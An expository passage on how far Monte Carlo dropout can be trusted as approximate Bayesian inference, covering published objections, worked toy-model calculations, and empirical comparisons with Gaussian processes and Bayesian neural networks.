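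## How far can the Bayesian interpretation be trusted?

Textbooks still teach MC dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes each pass as one sample from an approximate posterior. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the same account but warns that dropout can miss the full predictive distribution, especially far from the training data, because the masks do not explore the space of weights adequately. The research literature contains sharper objections, some to the mathematics of the derivation and others to the uncertainty estimates. These objections do not all matter equally to someone who only wants to know which predictions to distrust.

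### Why the spread need not shrink with more data

A posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, but the user of MC dropout fixes the dropout rate before training, and that rate determines much of the approximate posterior's spread. Ian Osband raised this problem in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer restated it as a lemma about duplicated data in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

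Suppose someone trains a network at a fixed dropout rate, then duplicates every training example and trains again. The average loss is unchanged for every setting of the weights, so the best weights and the spread of predictions across dropout masks are also unchanged. An agent that relies on dropout to estimate its uncertainty is therefore as uncertain after seeing a dataset a thousand times as after seeing it once. Under Bayes' rule, the copies would count as further observations and the posterior would narrow.

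Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived". The lemma also assumes a constant weight penalty, whereas the variational recipe reduces weight decay in proportion to 1/N. Under the recipe, duplicating the data would change the weights a little, but the spread would not vanish because the masks would still drop units at the same rate.

### A one-layer case

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the size of the spread for a very simple network, correcting an error in Osband's calculation of the best weights. The network has K weights and no input. Its output is

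f = Σₖ dₖwₖ

where each dₖ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Training should bring f close to n noisy observations whose mean is ȳ.

The expected squared error has three parts: the variance of f across masks, the squared distance between the mean of f and ȳ, and the scatter of the observations, which the weights cannot affect. For a given total weight, the variance across masks is smallest when all the weights are equal, so training drives them to a common value w. Then

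mean of f = K(1 − p)w

variance of f = Kp(1 − p)w²

and the part of the error that depends on w is

Kp(1 − p)w² + (K(1 − p)w − ȳ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and dividing by 2K(1 − p) gives pw + K(1 − p)w − ȳ = 0, so the best weight is

w = ȳ / (K(1 − p) + p)

Putting this back into the variance gives

Var[f] = Kp(1 − p)ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

For large K this is close to pȳ² / ((1 − p)K). Neither n nor the scatter of the observations appears in it.

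With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, setting p = 0.2 makes the denominator of w 400.2, so w = 0.025, the mean output is 9.995 and the variance is 8,000 / 400.2² = 0.050. At p = 0.5, w = 0.040, the mean output is 9.98 and the variance is 12,500 / 250.5² = 0.199. The mean is slightly below ȳ in both cases, but this bias becomes negligible in large networks.

Verdoja and Kyrki trained this network on two sets of 3,200 observations with mean 10, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. They drew a million outputs from each trained network. The table also lists the variance that a Bayesian analysis with a weak prior would assign to the estimated mean, which is the squared standard deviation divided by 3,200.

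| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Variance from the formula | Measured variance | Bayesian variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

For the less scattered data, dropout at p = 0.2 overstates the Bayesian variance by a factor of nearly 200. Quadrupling the number of observations would divide the values in the last column by four but leave the formula's values unchanged.

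The measurements fit the formula less well than Verdoja and Kyrki suggest. All four are higher than predicted, and the excess is larger for the more scattered data. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences to sampling noise, but a million draws are enough to estimate a variance to well within 1%. A more likely cause is that training on noisy data did not make the weights exactly equal. The variance for unequal weights is p(1 − p)Σwₖ². If the 500 weights had a mean of 0.026 and a standard deviation of about 0.017, this formula would give a variance close to the measured 0.076. The scatter of the data may therefore affect the dropout variance, though far less than under Bayes' rule, where it changes the variance a hundredfold.

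The dropout variance's dependence on ȳ² is perhaps its strangest feature. Adding 90 to every observation would leave the data equally informative and the Bayesian variance unchanged, but it would raise the dropout variance at p = 0.2 from 0.05 to 5.

### What changes in a larger network

The toy model has no input, so it cannot show how the spread differs between familiar and unfamiliar cases. It also lacks weight decay and an output bias. Adding a bias would change the result, because the bias could equal ȳ while every weight was zero, leaving no spread.

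Verdoja and Kyrki saw this in a non-linear network with several layers, one input and one output, trained on 32,000 examples. The target was a constant, 0.5, with noise added. The spread disappeared when the last layer had a bias. Without the bias, the spread was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate. On noise-free functions, again without the bias, the spread rose and fell with the size of the output. They did not vary the number of examples in either experiment, so their claim that more data leave the spread unchanged rests only on the formula.

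An older result conflicts with the toy model's prediction about the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in a network with hyperbolic-tangent units on the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide data. The formula implies that the higher rate should give 2.25 times the variance. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but after convergence the two uncertainty estimates were almost indistinguishable. Gal and Ghahramani suggested that both networks had converged to the mean and uncertainty of the same Gaussian process. The comparison covers only one dataset and one pair of rates, but it shows that a deep network can sometimes adjust its weights to offset the rate.

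The objection applies to both placements, and it applies most directly to last-layer dropout. With fixed features hₖ(x) and final weights wₖ, the variance of a single output or logit under last-layer dropout is exactly

p(1 − p) Σₖ wₖ²hₖ(x)²

This is the toy model's variance with features added. Exact Bayesian linear regression on the same features would give a variance that shrinks roughly as 1/N. All-layer dropout has no such simple formula because later non-linear layers reshape the noise from earlier masks, but the fixed dropout rates also keep that noise present as N grows.

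Verdoja and Kyrki found that the link between the spread of predictions and the size of the output is particularly visible with a dropout mask before the last linear layer. They suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, which is an argument against last-layer dropout for regression.

### Can a better dropout rate fix the width?

One could choose the dropout rate by looking at the data, which works in the toy model. A rate of about 0.0016 would reproduce the Bayesian variance for the less scattered observations, and a rate of about 0.135 would do so for the more scattered ones. The rate would then have to be lowered with each new batch of observations.

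Gal had already shown in his thesis that the best dropout rate in linear regression falls to zero as data accumulate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) concede that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy" and let the network learn the rate instead. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but point out that it does not guarantee how quickly the spread shrinks or how close it comes to the exact posterior.

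An apparently principled way to choose the dropout rate, based on variational theory, is to take the one with the highest evidence lower bound (ELBO). *Deep Insights* tested this on a small regression dataset, using networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. With the model precision τ set to 20 or 50, rates with a higher ELBO also had a higher log-likelihood on test data. With τ = 10, however, p = 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but did worse on the test data. When Gal repeated the τ = 10 experiment with 50 million training points, the two measures agreed again.

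Gal considers several explanations. The prior may dominate when there is little data relative to the size of the model, or the bound may be too loose. Or the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than part of the approximation to the posterior. In that case, changing the rate changes the posterior itself, and comparing ELBOs across rates compares bounds on different quantities.

With last-layer dropout, even a well-chosen rate corrects only the overall level of uncertainty. In the formula, with the weights held fixed, changing p multiplies a logit's variance by the same factor for every input, so an input with too little uncertainty relative to the others still has too little. All-layer dropout has more rates to adjust, and they can also change how uncertainty varies across inputs, but that variation is not guaranteed to match the posterior's.

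### A divergence that does not exist

The derivation minimises the KL divergence between the dropout distribution q and the posterior. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out that this divergence is undefined for on-off masks. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original derivation.

A distribution with a smooth density gives zero probability to any single exact value. Many people are about 1.7 metres tall, for example, but the probability of being exactly 1.7 metres tall, to infinitely many decimals, is zero. The posterior over weights has a smooth density, but the dropout distribution q puts all its probability on a finite list of exact weight settings, one for each mask. At each setting, the ratio inside the KL divergence therefore has a positive probability in the numerator and zero in the denominator. Mathematicians call q singular with respect to the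 posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani's narrow normal distributions and the finite prior in Gal's thesis were both ways round this difficulty. Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs lead to the same place. Suppose that q puts probability qⱼ on the weight setting ωⱼ, that there are D weights, and that each narrow normal has standard deviation σ. If the normals barely overlap,

KL ≈ −(D/2) log(2πeσ²) + Σⱼ qⱼ log [qⱼ / p(ωⱼ | X, Y)]

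As σ shrinks, the first term grows without limit, but it does not depend on where the points ωⱼ lie. Subtracting it leaves the second term, which Hron and colleagues call the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients are the ones dropout training already uses, so the repair changes the justification but not the algorithm. Their proof also drops two of the assumptions in Gal's version. One is that the squared length of the weight vectors grows with their dimension, which may not hold as training changes the weights.

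The repaired objective has a simple meaning. With a fixed dropout rate the probabilities qⱼ are constants, so minimising the quasi-KL divergence is the same as maximising

Σⱼ qⱼ log p(ωⱼ | X, Y)

Dropout training therefore optimizes the weights so that their thinned versions have the highest average log posterior density. That is a sensible goal, but a point can have high density even when the region around it contains little probability. For example, a one-dimensional posterior could have a narrow peak of height 4 and width 0.05, and a broad plateau of height 0.8 and width 1. The peak contains 20% of the probability and the plateau 80%, yet the point of highest density is in the peak.

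The quasi-KL divergence also differs from a true divergence in that its lower limit need not be zero, so its value does not measure how close q is to the posterior. The corresponding bound is not a bound on the probability of the data, and using it to choose the prior could favour models that dropout approximates well. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may explain why practitioners have had to choose prior settings by validation error.

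Hron and colleagues tried the new objective on a problem with a known answer, in which a normal distribution confined to a lower-dimensional subspace approximates one that fills the whole space. The best solution keeps the directions with the largest variance and is identical to principal component analysis, a standard method of data reduction. If a two-dimensional posterior has variances of 4 and 1 along its axes, the best approximation on a line has a variance of 4 along the first axis and none along the second. This is reasonable, though it discards part of the uncertainty. The example does not involve dropout masks, and they leave open whether the objective yields a good posterior approximation in general.

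Singularity affects both placements equally. *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout* (2020) makes the Bayesian interpretation conditional on dropout after every layer with weights, but the extra masks do not remove this problem. In the earlier example of a network with 647,000 weights, last-layer dropout allows 2⁵⁰⁰ masks and all-layer dropout allows 2¹⁷⁸⁴. Either placement therefore produces a finite set of weight settings, to which a smooth posterior assigns zero probability. This objection is probably the least damaging of the four in practice, because the repair leaves training and prediction unchanged.

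Hron and colleagues raise a separate objection to Gaussian dropout, which multiplies features by normally distributed noise instead of zeros and ones. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) first made the argument. Kingma and colleagues had interpreted the method as Bayesian in 2015, using a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. The area under this density is infinite, and for ordinary networks the area remains infinite after multiplying by the likelihood, so there is no posterior to approximate. Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights does not help, because the result can depend on the cut-offs. In a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, the posterior mean can tend to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the cut-offs move outward. This objection does not apply to MC dropout with on-off masks and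 a normal prior, where the posterior is well defined.

### A true model with zero probability

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude that it is not, based partly on a regression problem simple enough to have an exact solution. The true function is a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bell-shaped curves, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. The observations have normal noise with a known standard deviation of 0.25. The model has the same form as the true function, so a good method should be able to recover it.

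With ten weights there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, so the MC dropout posterior consists of 1,024 functions. The true function was not among them, so it had probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite. A MAP estimate also gave the true function probability zero and had an infinite divergence. The divergence was 3.2 for a normal distribution with independent weights and ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 for normal distributions that allow correlations between weights.

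Neither the zero probability nor the infinite divergence measures how wrong the predictions are. Any distribution over finitely many points gives zero probability to a true model drawn from a continuous distribution, even if the points are a thousand perfect samples from the exact posterior. The infinite divergence likewise restates the singularity that Hron and colleagues described.

A more telling criticism concerns where the points lie. Training chooses one vector of weights, m, and the masks determine all the others by setting some of its entries to zero. Take a linear regression with two uncorrelated inputs, a standard normal prior and noise variance 1, and suppose that after about 100 observations the exact posterior is centred on (2, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight. In this case dropout training also arrives at m = (2, 1). At p = 0.5, the approximate posterior then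 puts a probability of 0.25 on each of

(2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0)

The first is the centre of the true posterior. The second is the nearest of the others, and it is ten standard deviations away. The true posterior has one peak and the approximation has four, for reasons unrelated to the data. When a posterior does have several peaks, a single vector m cannot place points on them separately. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the many peaks of MC dropout, which look like a rich description of uncertainty, are an artefact of its design.

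The effect of this discreteness on predictions depends on how redundant the features are. In the example with two weights, the average prediction uses the weights (1, 0.5) and is half of what it should be. In Verdoja and Kyrki's network with 500 interchangeable weights, the average was almost exactly right and the outputs followed a nearly smooth bell curve, even though the distribution over weights was just as discrete. Le Folgoc and colleagues used ten localised curves, so dropping one removes most of the function near it. Wide networks have more redundancy, so the separate peaks may blur into one in their outputs. Dropout leaves isolated points in weight space whether it is applied to all layers or only the last, but last-layer dropout would be more likely to produce visible gaps in the predictions if the final feature layer were narrow.

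Le Folgoc and colleagues also interpret dropout as changing the model by giving each weight an on-off switch, which amounts to a prior belief that many weights are zero. Under this interpretation, training finds a point estimate of the weights, but no step updates the switch probabilities from the data, so prediction samples the switches from their prior. A Bayesian treatment of this model would learn those probabilities. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) develops a related interpretation in which the noise is part of the prior, and reports that inference methods based on it improve on ordinary MC dropout.

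*Deep Insights* gives a reason to think the form of q is less arbitrary than it looks. It examines a "spike and slab" prior, which sets a group of weights to exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws the group from a wide normal distribution. Under some further approximations, the best posterior approximation that treats the groups as independent has the same form, and it resembles dropout when its normal part becomes very narrow. But its probability of zero depends on the data and differs between groups, whereas ordinary dropout uses one rate for a whole layer. Gal describes searching over dropout rates as a partial imitation of the better solution.

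### Comparison with Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks

Even if all of these points hold, MC dropout might still reproduce the most useful feature of a Bayesian prediction, which is that uncertainty rises where data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026) tested this on artificial regression problems in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*.

The one-dimensional problem used a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3. The training data left out the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which tested interpolation, and the plots extended past the data to test extrapolation. Djupskås and colleagues used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They compared three methods:

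- a Gaussian process with a standard smooth covariance function, its settings fitted to the data;
- a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of hyperbolic-tangent units, whose weights they sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a Markov chain method that is slow but approaches the exact posterior;
- an MC dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15 on both hidden layers.

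The Gaussian process, the Bayesian network and MC dropout all fitted the curve better as the number of points grew. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends. The MC dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere.

With 50 points and four times as much noise, the Gaussian process and MC dropout became more uncertain near the data, while the Bayesian network changed little there. All three became more uncertain in the gap. The extra noise raised MC dropout's variance overall, but the variance was still about the same in the gap as elsewhere. The overall rise is a further sign that MC dropout's variance in deeper networks, unlike in the toy model, depends to some extent on the scatter in the data.

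The two-dimensional problem gave the same result. The target was a surface with rapid ripples inside a central circle, and the training data came only from outside it. To get a similar fit on the training region, Djupskås and colleagues trained the Gaussian process on 500 examples and a dropout network with two layers of 124 units on 10,000. The Gaussian process had a higher variance inside the circle. The dropout network had the same variance there as elsewhere, even though it made large errors inside the circle.

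Dropout networks trained from different random starting points varied noticeably. Four runs had mean squared errors between 0.14 and 0.33, and 100 runs averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The uncertainty was consistently flat across the four runs that Djupskås and colleagues plotted. When they pooled predictions from networks with different starting points, the uncertainty did rise in the gap and beyond the data, much as it did for the Bayesian methods, because the networks' predictions differed most where there was no data. Pooling networks trained without dropout resembled the Bayesian methods even more closely. The useful variation apparently came from the separate training runs and not from the masks, so this approach requires a training run for every network in the pool.

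These results seem to contradict the carbon dioxide experiment, in which Gal and Ghahramani saw the uncertainty of ReLU networks grow with distance from the data. Their networks were much larger, and *Deep Insights* reports that large models tend to give more uncertainty far from the data. The size effect that Verdoja and Kyrki described may also have contributed. ReLU features generally keep growing as an input moves away from the data, and dropping a larger feature changes the output more. If so, the spread grew because the features did, and did not reflect a lack of data. This growth does not occur in a gap between two groups of data, where the features need not be large. For shallow networks, there is also a theoretical limit on how far the uncertainty can rise in such a gap.

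The experiment does not isolate the effect of the inference method, because the Bayesian network and the dropout network also used different non-linear functions. Djupskås and colleagues chose the settings by an automatic search and kept them for all experiments, so they did not adjust the dropout rate to the amount of data. They say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects Monte Carlo dropout, and in the published abstract they say only that its estimates "may not be as reliable" as those of traditional Bayesian approaches.

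Their network was closer to all-layer than to last-layer dropout. It had dropout masks on both hidden layers but not on the input or output, so the first layer of weights was a point estimate. They did not test last-layer dropout, but its formula suggests a similar weakness. The spread of its predictions depends on the size of the features and final weights, and an input in a gap in the training data can have features no larger than those of a training example.

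### Useful rankings without a faithful posterior

Many applications require only a ranking of predictions from most to least doubtful. A hospital that can give a second reading to one scan in ten needs a good ordering of the scans, and multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not change that ordering or the AURC. For this purpose, it hardly matters that the spread has the wrong width or that the distribution over weights consists of isolated points.

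Some evidence supports this defence. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the mutual information from MC dropout fell in a narrow range. This might be good enough for picking the highest-scoring example, but not for a method that uses the scores as sampling weights, so its experiments used a richer approximate posterior. In medicine, Live Free or Dichotomize's 2017 summary of the study *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* reports that dropout uncertainty worked well for complex diagnostic models.

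Good benchmark results are weaker support for the Bayesian interpretation itself. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warn that researchers using the popular regression datasets have often compared models trained to convergence with baselines trained for a fixed number of steps. Errors can also be ranked well without dropout at prediction time. In the ImageNet experiments, the plain softmax value ranked them better than MC dropout did.

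The defence does not cover every failure either. If the spread grows with the size of the output, a regression model for house prices will rank expensive houses as uncertain even when it predicts them well. In the two-dimensional experiment of Djupskås and colleagues, the variance was the same where the network was accurate and where it was badly wrong, so ranking by variance would not have found the errors. Users therefore need to check that the ranking is useful on data like those the model will encounter, including any unfamiliar kinds that matter.

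Other uses depend on the absolute level of uncertainty. An agent that learns by trial and error has to explore less as it learns more, so its uncertainty must fall at roughly the right speed. Gal and Ghahramani's simulated agent learned faster with dropout than with occasional random moves, but *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports the opposite on four randomly chosen Atari games. There, an agent that explored by dropout at a rate of 0.5 did worse than the same kind of agent with occasional random moves, and sometimes worse than one that moved entirely at random. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the dropout agent's average score never rose above −17 in 50 million steps.

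The suspected cause was another concern of Osband's, separate from his lemma, which the paper repeats. In a large network trained to convergence, all the masks may end up giving the same prediction on every training example. The paper used a high dropout rate of 0.5 to counteract this. Verdoja and Kyrki's network with an output bias was an extreme case, with no spread at all on noisy data. A fixed dropout rate can therefore leave too much uncertainty after a lot of data or too little after a small amount, depending on the network and how long it trains.

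## Why does dropout in only the last layer change predictions so little?

When dropout is applied only just before the final linear layer, the logits vary from pass to pass, but their average equals the logits that standard dropout computes. Averaging over dropout masks can therefore change the prediction only through the softmax, the one step after that layer. This usually lowers confidence without changing the predicted class. The exact size of the effect can be found with a short calculation, but it is much harder to find when masks are applied deeper in the network.

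### The mean and variance of a logit

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the features that enter the final layer, w₁, …, wₙ the weights for one class and b its bias. Suppose the network scales the features it keeps by 1/(1 − p). The logit is then

z = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼsⱼ + b

where each sⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Each sⱼ has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), and the draws are independent, so

E[z] = w·h + b

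Var[z] = (p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ wⱼ²hⱼ²

The mean is exactly the logit from a deterministic pass. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. (The earlier formula, with p(1 − p), describes the same variance for a network that doesn't rescale its features during training and therefore has weights larger by 1/(1 − p).)

The logits of different classes do not vary independently. Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The Dropout Learning Algorithm*, show that dropping a unit makes the outputs it feeds vary together, whereas dropping individual connections leaves them independent. This matters because the softmax ignores any change that all logits share. With two classes, A and B, the prediction depends only on the margin, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B. The formulas above also apply to the margin if wⱼ stands for the difference between the two classes' weights.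 The probability of A is then

σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

### A worked example with 16 masks

Suppose four features have values (2, 1, 1, 0.5) and margin weights (1, −0.5, 0.5, 1), with no bias and a dropout rate of p = 0.5. The features contribute 2, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to the margin, so under dropout its mean is 2.5 and its variance is 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.75. A deterministic pass gives class A a probability of σ(2.5) = 0.924.

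Each pass doubles the features it keeps, so feature 1 adds 4 or 0 to the margin, feature 2 adds −1 or 0, and features 3 and 4 each add 1 or 0. The table lists all 16 masks, which are equally likely.

| Mask on features 2, 3, 4 (1 = kept) | Margin with feature 1 kept | Probability of A | Margin with feature 1 dropped | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.731 |
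| 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.953 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.731 |

The 16 probabilities average 0.795, so the predicted class is still A, but with confidence 0.13 lower. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.27 to 0.51, and 0.17 of that 0.51 is epistemic. Most of the disagreement comes from feature 1. The average probability is 0.985 with it and 0.605 without it. The other three features matter mainly when feature 1 is missing, and the probability then ranges from 0.269 to 0.881.

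The deterministic pass also averages over the 16 masks, but it uses a geometric mean. The odds of A against B under any mask are exp(margin), so the geometric mean of the odds is exp(2.5), which corresponds to a probability of 0.924. Baldi and Sadowski prove this identity for the logistic function in *Understanding Dropout* and note a similar result for the softmax. With last-layer dropout, standard and MC dropout therefore average the same thinned networks and differ only in the kind of average.

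They also estimate the gap between the two averages. If the probabilities have mean E and variance V across masks, the ordinary average minus the geometric one is roughly V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V). This is negative when E is above 0.5 and positive when it is below, so the ordinary average is usually closer to 0.5. In the example, the estimate has the right sign but is much too small: −0.035, when the actual gap is −0.129. The estimate comes from an expansion around 0.5, and most of the 16 probabilities are far from that value.

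### When the predicted class can change

With two classes and p = 0.5, averaging over all masks never changes the predicted class. Every mask has an opposite that keeps exactly the features it drops, and the two masks' margins lie equally far above and below the mean. If the mean is positive, the lower margin reduces the probability by at least as much as the higher margin raises it, but the pair's average probability still exceeds 0.5. Averaging can therefore lower confidence but not raise it. A small random sample of masks can still give a different class when the mean margin is close to zero.

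At other dropout rates the margins are not symmetric, and the predicted class can change. Suppose p = 0.2, the bias contributes 4.2 to the margin and a single feature contributes −4. The mean margin is 0.2, so a deterministic pass gives A a probability of 0.55. In 80% of random passes, the feature is kept and its contribution is scaled up to −5, so the margin is −0.8. In the other 20%, the feature is dropped and the margin is 4.2. The average probability of A is 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.985 = 0.445, so the prediction changes to B.

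With three classes, averaging over dropout passes can change the predicted class even at p = 0.5. Suppose the deterministic logits are 0.2 for A and 0 for B and C, and B's logit is the sum of a feature's contribution of 4 and a bias of −4. A deterministic pass chooses A with a probability of 0.38. Dropout either doubles the feature's contribution or removes it, so B's logit is either 4 or −4, which gives B a probability of 0.96 or 0.01. The average probability is 0.48 for B and 0.28 for A.

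Both reversals require a small mean margin and a single feature with a large influence. An experiment on very small networks suggests that such cases have little effect on overall accuracy. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) trained networks with two hidden layers of 10 ReLU units on seven two-class problems, including pairs of MNIST digits and pairs of forest types. They dropped each hidden unit with probability 0.5, so each network had 2²⁰ possible masks, few enough to evaluate every one. Across 50 networks per problem, the test errors of the geometric and ordinary averages never differed by more than 0.75%. The deterministic pass only approximates the geometric average when two layers are masked, but its test error did not differ significantly from that of the geometric average on any problem.

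That experiment overstates the effect of a last-layer mask. With two classes, p = 0.5 and a mask on only the second hidden layer, the geometric and ordinary averages would agree on every class, by the symmetry argument. The experiment also measured only errors, and the 16-mask example shows that the probabilities can change considerably without changing the errors.

### How large the variance is in a trained network

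Real networks have many more than four features, but the variance can still be large. If 512 features contribute equally to a margin of 2.5, the variance at p = 0.5 is 2.5²/512 = 0.012, and averaging lowers the probability of 0.924 by only about 0.0004. If each feature contributes either 0.1 or −0.1, and these contributions mostly cancel to leave a margin of about 2.5, the variance is 512 × 0.01 = 5.12, slightly more than in the four-feature example.

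Training with the mask discourages this kind of cancellation. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, show that random masks add a penalty to the expected training loss in logistic regression, as they do in the linear case described earlier, and that this penalty doesn't depend on the labels. For one example, it is approximately

½ P(1 − P) × Var[margin]

where P is the predicted probability from a deterministic pass. Training therefore reduces the variance of the margin, especially on examples where the model is unsure. These are also the examples where a large variance would be most likely to change the class.

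In the 16-mask example, the exact penalty is 0.208 and the approximation gives 0.167. Wager and colleagues also found that the approximation tends to underestimate the penalty for confident predictions. When they classified newsgroup posts using 22,000 features and 1,000 examples, it was accurate for most of training. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) argues that the series expansion behind the approximation does not converge for dropout. This objection does not affect the exact penalty.

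The penalty also helps explain which inputs keep a large spread. A feature adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its value is zero, so a rare feature can keep a large weight if it makes predictions confident whenever it is active. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of cases, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test cases with at least one useful feature active, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout training and 0.66 with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. An input that depends on one such feature resembles the worked example, where one feature determines most of the margin.

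### Training end to end or refitting the last layer

The formulas for the mean and variance hold for any weights, but the size of the variance depends on whether the dropout mask was present while the earlier layers were being trained.

In end-to-end training, the earlier layers can adapt to the mask by producing several copies of a useful feature. Replacing feature 1 in the example with four features that each contribute 0.5 keeps the mean margin at 2.5 but reduces the variance from 4.75 to 1.75. When only the last layer is refitted on stored features, as Brosse and colleagues did, training can shrink weights or spread them over existing features, but it can't create new copies. The refitted layer is a logistic regression on fixed inputs, so the analysis by Wager and colleagues applies to it directly. Brosse and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian theory may not hold exactly for this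 two-stage procedure.

To isolate the effect of sampling at test time, an experiment has to compare random passes with a deterministic pass through the same trained network. The equality of mean logits applies to these two ways of predicting with the same weights. A network trained from the start with a last-layer mask has different weights from one trained without dropout, so their predictions can differ for reasons other than sampling. Refitting the last layer also changes its weights, though not the features.

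### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

With last-layer dropout, predictions depend on the input only through its features h(x). If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar object the features (2, 1, 1, 0.5), it gets the same 16 margins as a familiar object with those features, and therefore the same confidence (0.795) and spread. No dropout rate or number of passes can distinguish the two objects. Dropout in earlier layers could distinguish them, because removing units there might change their features differently.

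An unfamiliar input may give the final layer unusually weak or unusually large features. Weak features produce a small margin, so a deterministic pass would also show low confidence. Large features increase confidence. Doubling all four features in the example quadruples the variance of the margin but also doubles its mean, so the average probability of A rises from 0.795 to 0.828. As the features continue to grow, the average approaches 0.844, while the deterministic probability approaches 1. The mask limits confidence here only because one feature dominates. With 512 equal contributions, almost no mask would reverse the margin's sign, and the average would also approach 1.

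Consistent with this limitation, Ovadia and colleagues observed less uncertainty on shifted and unfamiliar data with dropout in only the last layer than with dropout in more layers. Brosse and colleagues describe the last-layer approach as "committed to a single representation".

### Why uncertainty cannot rise between two clusters

The variance formula imposes a stricter limit on a network with one hidden layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the output variance of such a network is a convex function of the input. On a line segment, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints. So if the variance is low at two clusters of data, it must also be low everywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap.

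The theorem assumes a fully connected network with ReLU units, a mask on the hidden layer and none on the input. With only one hidden layer, this is last-layer dropout. The proof has three steps:

1. The first layer has fixed weights, so the value aⱼ(x) that enters each hidden unit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The unit's feature is hⱼ = max(0, aⱼ). Its square is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other, which makes it convex.
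3. The variance is a sum of these squares with non-negative coefficients, and such a sum is also convex.

For example, suppose a network has a single input x, two hidden units with features max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output weights of 1. With dropout applied to those units at p = 0.5, the output variance is x². If the data lie near x = −1 and x = 1, the variance is about 1 at the data and zero at x = 0, the middle of the gap, where a Bayesian would expect it to be highest.

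The result applies to the outputs of a regression model and the logits or margins of a classifier, but not to the variance of the softmax probabilities. Where it applies, no change of prior, weight decay or training method can avoid it. Foong and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units directly to reproduce a variance curve with a bulge in the middle, but its variance remained convex and almost flat. They also fitted the same kind of network to two clusters of points in two dimensions. A Gaussian process and a slow but accurate sampling method, used as references, gave markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The uncertainty from MC dropout was no higher between the clusters than at the data.

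Fixed features alone do not cause this failure. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Bayesian linear regression on fixed features becomes more uncertain between clusters of data if it allows correlations between the output weights. Correlated errors in the weights can cancel where the data constrain the output and add up elsewhere. Dropout removes each feature independently, so its variance has no terms that could cancel. A last-layer method that allows these correlations could therefore become more uncertain in the gap, but it still could not distinguish two inputs with identical features.

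Masking the input as well does not fully remove the restriction. Foong and colleagues show that in a network with one hidden layer, the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the highest variance among any set of points that surround it.

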